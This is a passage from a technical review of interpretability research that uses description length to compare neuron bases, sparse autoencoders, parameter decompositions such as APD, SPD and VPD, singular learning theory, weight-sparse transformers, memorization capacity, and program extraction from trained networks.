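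*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study from the same company, Goodfire, supports part of the claim. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many groups of neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. When the descriptions were used to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

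Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examine what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also address two other objections to neurons, finding that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, and that although facts depended on many neurons, these neurons generally represented related concepts.

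In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

A neuron code is still not short. In the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, the model kept 320 of 4,096 neurons per token in each layer. Naming those 320 takes about 1,615 bits, and sending their values at 8 bits each takes another 2,560. The total, about 4,175 bits, is roughly three times the 1,405 bits for the GPT-2 SAE, though the two figures involve different models and different kinds of error. The neuron code doesn't need a learned dictionary, but this saves few bits per token when many tokens share the dictionary.

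The number of neurons needed also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Fewer units may be enough for tracing circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

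By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an older vision model, principal components give more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons do. Cammarata attributes the illegible late layers of InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture that later designs fixed, so both results could be right for the networks they concern.

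### Dictionaries that disagree

If SAEs found the network's own features, dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs should largely agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

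"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents lowered the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information that it lacked, which means the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Others raised the error because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, and these could replace similar latents in it.

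Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training another SAE on the dictionary vectors of an existing one. A latent for Einstein split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of the parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs, so widening a dictionary combines existing features as well as adding missing ones. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

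Even SAEs of the same size learn different sets of latents in different training runs. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs for Llama 3 8B with different random starting values had only 30% of their latents in common. Delisle and Tan found that the latents with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions were the least reproducible. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

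They trace this to the dominant component that massive activations create. Suppose an activation is (c, 0). One latent along (1, 0) reconstructs it exactly. Two latents at an angle α above and below that direction, each with the value c/(2 cos α), also reconstruct it exactly, because their sideways parts cancel. Any angle below 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and TopK treats them all equally as long as they stay within its limit on active latents. A penalty on the latents' values favors smaller angles, since the values add up to c/cos α, which is smallest when both latents point along the component.

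Adding such a penalty to TopK raised the reproducibility of GPT-2's top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant component before training also made the top latents more reproducible, with 73% to 99.5% recurring in the affected models. But across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred even after this correction, so the dominant component explains the worst disagreement but does not explain much of the rest.

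More data or better optimization may not remove feature absorption or differences between training runs. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* analyzes a simple model with unlimited data and finds that the objective itself can reward merging and splitting features. Each latent the SAE learns also changes what remains to be explained, which can cause both problems. The paper also distinguishes finding a feature's direction from finding the inputs on which it is active, since an SAE can get one right and the other wrong.

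Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which an SAE reconstructs an activation perfectly but gets the feature strengths wrong. Three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the layer has only two dimensions. The last two features point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the correct dictionary vectors returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Its residual is zero, but it misses the third feature and reports only a fifth of the second's strength. Cui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best SAE is unique and recovers the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, because two features are then almost never present together.

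### Letting description length choose

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to settle such choices by description length. This works well for the dominant component, because one latent takes fewer bits to describe than several that cancel. In the example from Cui and colleagues, however, the shortest exact code has two active latents, while the true code has three. Description length can therefore select the simplest description of the activations without identifying how they were produced.

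As with feature splitting, its choice also depends on which codes are allowed. Leask and colleagues consider inputs with one of three colors and one of three shapes. An SAE can have six latents, one for each color and shape, or nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". If all combinations are equally common, the results are:

| Code | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent coded separately | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits |
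| All latents coded jointly | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

Either vocabulary can give the shorter description of the same data, depending on how the latents are coded. If they are coded separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer, the nine-latent dictionary gives shorter codes. Its three extra vectors take about 16,000 bits, at 768 numbers per vector and 7 bits per number, so its total description becomes shorter only after about 16,000 inputs. If the latents are coded jointly, both dictionaries give codes of the same length, and the dictionary of separate colors and shapes gives the shorter total because it is smaller.

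Block codes have a further ambiguity, because rotating the vectors within a block and adjusting the coordinates to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The data can therefore determine the subspace that a block spans but not its axes. Subspaces may also be the more reproducible unit in ordinary SAEs. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual latents often don't recur between runs, but the subspaces they span largely do. Dooms and colleagues found that bilinear autoencoders with different assumptions learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspace of the activations.

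### Random networks

Even if every training run produced the same vocabulary, that vocabulary might reflect the input rather than anything the network learned. In 2025, researchers tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents still looked interpretable by the usual aggregate measures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives, such as a random network.

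There are two main explanations for the result. The input may already consist of many sparse features, which a random network largely preserves, or the random network may itself create or amplify such structure. The input alone can be enough to give a short code with clear descriptions. Suppose a network only replaces each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens with a random vector of 768 numbers. A dictionary with one latent per token then reconstructs every activation exactly with an L0 of 1. The code takes at most 15.6 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw numbers at 7 bits each. Spread over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds less than a third of a bit per token. Every latent has a perfect description, such as "active on the word *cat*", even though the network has learned nothing.

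Compression of activations is therefore evidence that they have structure, but not that training created it. To show that training did, researchers would have to compare the trained network with a random one of the same architecture, on the same text and at the same permitted error. Even then, training might not shorten the description, because it can make an activation depend on more of the preceding text, and an activation that carries more information may take more bits to describe. Individual latents would be more convincing evidence if they tracked something no single token reveals and had no counterpart in the random network. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but average scores for interpretability and reconstruction do not show which ones.

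## Describing the weights

SAEs and block codes describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. The weights and the nonlinear functions between them carry out that computation. Even a very short description of the activations at two successive layers does not explain how the network computes the second from the first.

Connecting two SAE dictionaries does not easily give a short description of the weights between them. Two SAEs with 25,000 latents each have 625 million possible connections, while a weight matrix that maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers has only about 590,000 entries. Nothing in SAE training makes the connections sparse, and wider dictionaries add more of them even if the layer does something simple. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer that only applies a linear map, which a sparse dictionary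 can describe with more and more latents.

One proposal is to decompose the weights instead. The weights are a fixed list of numbers, and the parts must add up to that list, so splitting a mechanism into ever finer parts now carries a penalty. For the linear map, the best decomposition is a single part that contains the whole map.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Let θ be all the weights of a network, written as one long vector. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of Braun and colleagues, looks for parameter components P₁ to P_C, each as long as θ, such that

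θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Ideally, each component holds one mechanism, such as whatever the network uses to recall that the sky is blue, even if it extends over several layers. Training repeats four steps:

1. Add up all the components and penalize the squared difference from θ.
2. Run the original network on an input x and estimate how much each component contributes to the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
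3. Add up only the k components with the largest attributions, and run the network on x again with this sum as its weights.
4. Penalize the difference between the two outputs, and penalize the k components for being complicated.

The attribution uses the gradient, which gives the effect on each output of a small change in the weights:

attribution² = average over outputs of (gradient of the output · P_c)²

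This is a linear estimate of the effect of removing the component. The complexity in step 4 is the sum of the ranks of the component's weight matrices. A rank-one matrix reads the activation along a single direction and writes its result along a single direction, and a rank-r matrix is a sum of r such matrices. Rank has no useful gradient, so APD penalizes a smooth substitute.

The penalties approximate a description length for each input. To tell a receiver which components the network used on x, a sender gives each one's index, plus α bits for every unit of rank:

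bits for x = (active components) × log₂ C + α × (total rank of the active components)

With 1,000 components, an index takes about 10 bits. If α is 8, two rank-one components take 36 bits when both are active, while one merged rank-two component takes 26. Merging two equally common components shortens the average message if each is active on more than about 62% of the inputs that activate the other. A larger α raises this threshold, so α determines how finely the method divides the network.

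The formula assumes that the receiver already has the components. The components add up to the weights, so an exact set of them cannot have a shorter description than the weights. APD therefore aims for a short description of what the network does with one input, rather than of the network itself.

Matching the output on every input is also too weak a test. Someone could train a separate small expert for each of the network's tasks, without looking inside the network, and define one last component as θ minus the sum of the experts. The components would add up to θ and each input would need only one expert, but no component would reflect how the network works. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that removing any combination of the unused components, partly or completely, leaves the output unchanged. The false decomposition fails this requirement because adding the last component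 back without all the experts would ruin the output. APD checks the requirement only indirectly, through the attributions.

### Results on toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks with known mechanisms. In the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, so there should be one component per column. With five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were 11% too short, which resembles shrinkage in SAEs. With 40 features in ten dimensions, they were 6.5% too short. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two components for the five features and ten for the 40.

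Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, even when the neurons were split between two layers. Some components also computed part of a second function, more often in the two-layer network. APD did worst on a hand-built network that computed four trigonometric functions, where even a hand-picked run assigned some weights to the wrong component.

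APD is impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network and the method works only within a narrow range of settings. Nobody would know the right value of one setting, k, in advance for a real model. Gradients can also badly underestimate a component's effect, for instance when an attention head focuses so strongly on one position that small changes make no difference.

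### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Describing a subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of about 590,000. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

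SPD also replaces attributions and k with a learned prediction. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the network's output. The lower g is, the more the subcomponent may shrink, and at g = 0 it may disappear. This random sampling directly tests whether unused subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Another penalty pushes every g toward zero, so g should stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

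SPD recovered the known mechanisms in APD's main toy models and in two harder ones. But it finds only rank-one pieces of single matrices, so researchers have to group them into full components afterwards. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers, but applied it to only one layer of GPT-2.

### A whole language model

The largest model that researchers have completely decomposed in this way appears to be a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a method they call VPD. Besides using random multipliers, VPD searches for the permitted multipliers that damage the output most and trains the subcomponents to be robust to them. It also penalizes subcomponents for being important on many inputs, because a single rank-one matrix can combine unrelated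 mechanisms.

They left out the embedding, which holds about 39 million of the parameters, so "completely" needs a qualification. They split the other 28 million, which are in 24 matrices, into subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and on average 205 were important at any one position in a text.

Naming 205 subcomponents out of 10,000 takes about 1,440 bits. The GPT-2 SAE takes almost the same number, 1,405, to describe the activations at one layer, whereas the 205 subcomponents cover all the layers of this smaller model. But the receiver also needs the subcomponents themselves, each of which consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. That adds up to between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they describe.

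The short description also loses accuracy:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss. The 1,440-bit description corresponds to the fourth row, so it predicts only as well as the model did after 12% of training. The figure for OpenAI's largest GPT-4 SAE was 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer, but the two models are too different to compare closely.

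Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents and measured how far the output moved. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore change the output drastically. This matters for combining explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, since the parts that explain one input must not disturb another. Full robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a search can add up tiny amounts of interference from many idle parts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

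For the same number of active parts, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective. The decomposition did make it possible to change the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one subcomponent by hand. It does not yet explain how subcomponents interact through the nonlinear functions between matrices, so the VPD paper treats the description length of the weights in use as only a proxy for that of the computation.

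### The code length of a degenerate model

Components that add up to the exact weights also reproduce their arbitrary details, such as a random invertible matrix that can be hidden in a network without changing its function. A code that only has to convey the model's predictions can omit these details. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues calculate how much shorter such a code can be in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025).

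They consider a two-part code for n data points. Its redundancy is the number of bits it takes beyond an ideal code based on the true probabilities. In an ordinary statistical model, every one of the d parameters has its own effect on the predictions. Like the dictionary entries in *Structuring Sparsity*, each parameter takes log √n = ½ log n, and the total is

redundancy ≈ (d/2) log n

Neural networks are different because many changes to their weights hardly affect the predictions. The sender can therefore specify a region of almost equally good settings instead of one exact setting. Let V(ε) be the share of all permitted settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best. Specifying this region takes a description of length log(1/V(ε)). The right tolerance is about ε = 1/n, because an error of 1/n per data point adds up to only a constant over n points.

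What remains is to find how fast the region shrinks with ε. A theorem used in singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies such degenerate models, gives

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for small ε, where c is a constant, λ is called the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/n and taking the logarithm yields

redundancy ≈ λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

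plus a constant. For an ordinary model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the earlier formula. For a degenerate model, λ is smaller than d/2.

Three models with two weights each show the difference. Suppose there are a million data points, so that log₂ n is about 20. If the loss rises by w₁² + w₂² away from the best setting, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1 and the model takes about 20 bits, ignoring constants. If the loss rises by w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ and the model takes about 10 bits. If the loss rises by only w₁⁴, λ is ¼ and the model takes about 5 bits.

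The proof assumes a very large number of independent data points and a true distribution that the network can represent exactly. It shows that a code of this length exists, but not how to construct one in practice for a language model. It also doesn't explain the model, because λ gives only the length of a description.

### Rounding and factorizing Pythia

For a trained network, the relevant quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the value of λ in the neighborhood of its weights. Urdshals and colleagues connect it to ordinary compression with an informal argument. Rounding every weight to a grid with spacing h divides the space of weights into cells of volume h^d. If a cell is to fit inside the region of low loss, h^d can be no larger than V(ε), so the number of bits per weight must be at least about

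(LLC ÷ d) × log₂(1/ε)

A cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin region, so this condition is not sufficient.

They tested the connection on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. To estimate a checkpoint's LLC, they let its weights drift randomly near their trained values and measured the average rise in loss, which is small if the model is highly degenerate. They then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, a large increase that multiplies perplexity by about 1.65.

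Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more rounding levels. The relation was close to linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. The formula predicts that the relation is linear in bits, the logarithm of the number of levels. Urdshals and colleagues describe it as linear in bits in one place and in levels in another, but the two would look similar over a narrow range.

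Other kinds of compression followed the LLC less closely:

| Method | Relation to the LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimize loss | Linear over much of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Increasing, with poorer linear fits |
| Factorizing matrices into thinner ones | Mostly increasing, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
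| Noise proportional to each weight | Higher LLC mostly means less tolerance, as expected |
| Noise of equal size for all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads | Too irregular to compare |

Even the straight lines are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because both the LLC and the number of levels generally rise during training. Plotting the levels against the training step gives similar curves. A stricter test would compare models trained for equally long but with different LLCs. The LLC estimates may also be biased, since nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer and the estimates depend on the settings of the random drift.

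### Networks trained to have few weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to describe. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

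They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. A circuit's nodes are neurons or single channels that a layer reads or writes, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. They held every node outside the circuit at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict code equally well.

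The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main parts to the rest of the network.

A simplified circuit for closing nested lists has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages the number of opening brackets over the text so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. The four edges describe only what the circuit's channels do for this task. Six channels in the circuit have 283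 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified version have another 1,217.

Sparse weights don't automatically make a model shorter to describe. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and perhaps 16 for its value. The sparse model is then shorter than a dense one only if it has fewer than about 58% as many nonzero weights as the dense model has weights. Doubling the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed adds only one bit per nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a model this way improved both its predictions and its circuits.

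Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. Instead, they tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second, similar test had a weaker effect.

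*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could each be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. This removes the need to learn a separate set of components, but only for models trained to be sparse, which takes a lot of compute.

### Memorized facts

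Better methods can't shorten a description indefinitely, because some of what a network learns has no shorter form. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences to measure how much of this incompressible information a model can hold. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the sequence carried 704. If the trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a sender can transmit it in 100 bits to a receiver who has the same model, so the model has memorized the other 604.

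The total number of memorized bits rose with the number of sequences, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds on capacity, since a better training procedure might store more.

The memorized bits set a minimum length for any description of the model's input-output behavior. A sender could transmit a description that reproduces the model's predictions, then use it to encode the random sequences in fewer bits. Since random data can't be compressed, the description must be at least about as long as the number of bits it saves on the sequences. If a model has 16-bit weights and has memorized as much as it can, no such description can be much more than four times shorter than the weights.

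The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter in an adapter (a small set of weights added to a trained model) for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels.

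A language model trained on real text may have memorized far less text than it could hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is only 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens used to train one such model. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize less about each text as the training set grows. They note that language models remain useful when their parameters are rounded to less than 2 bits each. A rounded model cannot hold 3.6 bits per parameter, so either the original held less than that or the rounding erased some of what it had stored.

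However, their measure for real text excludes whatever a larger reference model predicts equally well. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as a person's birthplace, may therefore count as generalization, although it still takes bits to describe because it can't be derived from other people's birthplaces. At 2 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold 2 gigabytes of facts. Even if it used only a tenth of that capacity, a complete description would need 200 megabytes for facts alone, about as much as the plain text of 400 novels.

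A description can avoid this by leaving facts out, which may barely change the average loss. It can instead keep them in a long table that people consult one entry at a time. A parameter decomposition with one component per fact would work like such a table. Few components would be active on any input, but the full list would grow with the number of facts the model stores.

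## Programs extracted from trained networks

A learned rule often has a short description, unlike a list of memorized facts. For example, a few lines of code might entirely replace a network that has learned to add binary numbers. Such a program usually describes the network's input-output behavior, although researchers have also written programs for parts of its internal computation.

A full account of the length has three parts:

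description length = program + corrections + weights still in use

The corrections cover the inputs on which the program and the network disagree. Suppose they disagree on a share q of inputs, and there are M possible outputs. For each input, the sender has to report whether the program is wrong and, if it is, which of the other outputs is right:

corrections per input = H(q) + q × log₂(M − 1)

If a network answers with one of 26 letters and a program matches it 90% of the time, correcting the program's output takes 0.93 bits per input. Sending the letters without a program would take up to 4.7 bits per input. The corrections add up as inputs accumulate, but the sender transmits the weights only once. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each takes 160,000 bits, so after about 170,000 inputs, sending the network takes fewer bits than correcting the program.

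### From recurrent networks to Python

An early automatic method is MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Opening the AI black box*. It converts recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state h from each step to the next:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here x is the input, y is the output, and f and g are small networks. MIPS has four steps:

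1. Find the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy on test data.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Look for discrete variables in the hidden states.
4. Find formulas for how those variables change, and insert them into a Python template.

The simplification uses the same freedom that allows a random matrix to be hidden in a network without changing its outputs. MIPS looks for a matrix that makes the hidden numbers interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. Without this step, the program extracted from a network that adds up the last five numbers had five intertwined variables and constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs compute the same function, so the length of the first is a poor measure of the function's complexity.

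When a network works with integers or bits, its hidden states tend to form a regular pattern. If a one-dimensional state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. States that encode b bits form 2ᵇ clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. With c and d as the next two input bits, MIPS found these rules:

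new output bit = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry bit = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is column addition in binary. The Python program has 11 lines and about 220 characters, or nearly 1,800 bits at 8 bits per character. A table of both output bits for all eight combinations of the three input bits takes only 16 bits. Most of the Python text is a template that every MIPS program shares, so the difference is due more to the language than to the network. However, no finite table can cover integers of any size, so a formula is much more useful for them.

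Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into another list. They included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, and counted a task as solved only if the extracted program was perfect too. MIPS solved 32 of them with programs that need no corrections or weights, at least on the test inputs. The weights remain the only exact description for the other 30.

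The tasks MIPS did not solve include finding the largest number so far, checking whether parentheses balance, and adding in bases 3 to 7. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorted the pattern of hidden states, so MIPS got a few integers wrong and no formula fit. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number, stored continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program for binary addition is correct for any binary numbers, but the proof does not cover the network.

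### A transformer built for extraction

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) made extraction easier by changing the network. Their Discrete Transformer replaces the residual stream, where features can overlap, with a list of separate numbers at each position. Every part of the network appends a number to this list. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, while small networks combine two numbers from the list into one. The final output is a weighted sum of all the numbers on the list.

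Early in training, each part reads a blend of the numbers on the list. A setting called the temperature falls during training, and each blend narrows to a single number. The researchers can then translate the parts one at a time. They test whether an attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or whether it copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For a small network, they use symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the network's inputs and outputs. Finally, they work backward from the output, dropping the numbers with tiny weights, until everything depends only on the input.

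One model learned to report whether exactly one of the last two bits, p and q, is 1. With rounded constants, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (q − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17p + 0.17q

Multiplying this out gives 0.99p + 0.99q − 2.00pq + 0.01, which is p + q − 2pq apart from rounding. The constants 0.41 and 3.57 are arbitrary results of training and disappear in the simplified formula.

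The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. On the other four, accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for balanced parentheses, 67% for dividing binary numbers by 3, and 2% for simulating motion in a magnetic field. According to the same comparison, MIPS is perfect on 21 of the 24, so the special architecture did not solve more of them. The architecture's advantage is that it also handles continuous quantities, such as moving averages and the height of a falling object, with small errors. The success rate also depends on the choice of tasks, since Zhang and colleagues left out those whose rules cannot be written in basic arithmetic, such as recognizing palindromes.

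Researchers could also influence which program they extracted by changing the model's architecture. A model that finds the larger of two numbers normally calculates it, but when they removed the small networks, it copied the larger number with an attention head. Larger models gave longer programs with redundant steps and no gain in accuracy. The length of an extracted program therefore depends partly on the architecture, even when the behavior stays the same.

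Because each head in this architecture copies one value at a time, a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows. Like the results from OpenAI's weight-sparse models, these results show that researchers can train a network to be readable, but not that they can read an ordinary one.

### Translating ordinary transformers

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, translating small transformers that have GPT-2's design and were trained in the standard way into a RASP dialect called D-RASP.

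A D-RASP program begins with two variables, which hold the token at each position and the position itself. It has four main operations:

- *Select* uses a matrix to give each pair of positions a score.
- *Aggregate* converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far.
- *Element-wise operations* apply a function at each position separately, as MLP blocks do.
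- *Project* turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

One part of a transformer does not fit this scheme. Layer normalization divides each activation by its own standard deviation, so the effect of one contribution depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed scale γ′ can replace this division with a negligible change in the model's behavior:

(x − x̄) ÷ √(σ²(x) + ε) × γ + β → (x − x̄) × γ′ + β

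Here x̄ and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the numbers in the activation x, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are learned. Other researchers had already fine-tuned language models to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

If the replacement is exact, a theorem guarantees a D-RASP program that gives the same outputs as the transformer on every input within its maximum length, and shows how to calculate the program from the weights. The activations at every layer are linear functions of the program's variables, so the program is faithful to the transformer's internal computation as well as its outputs, but it translates the transformer without compressing it.

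The program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. A simple count reproduces the sizes that Huang and colleagues report for models with four attention heads per layer. The program starts with 2 variables. In the first layer, each head adds an averaged copy of every variable, which brings the total to 10, and the MLP block adds a transformed copy of each of those, which brings it to 20. Every layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by 10. Each head also needs a *select* line for every pair of variables. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million *select* lines. The full program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

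To shorten the extracted program, Huang and colleagues attach a switch to each connection and train the switches to leave as few connections as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. They begin with whole groups of lines, so they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a simple one from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position".

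For a model that finds the most frequent character in a string, both the 56 lines and the 16 million shrank to three. The program averages the token vectors to get each character's share of the string, then uses the shares as output scores. In ABBCB, B has a share of 0.6, so the program outputs B. Another program copies strings with no repeated tokens. It labels each position with the token before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token there.

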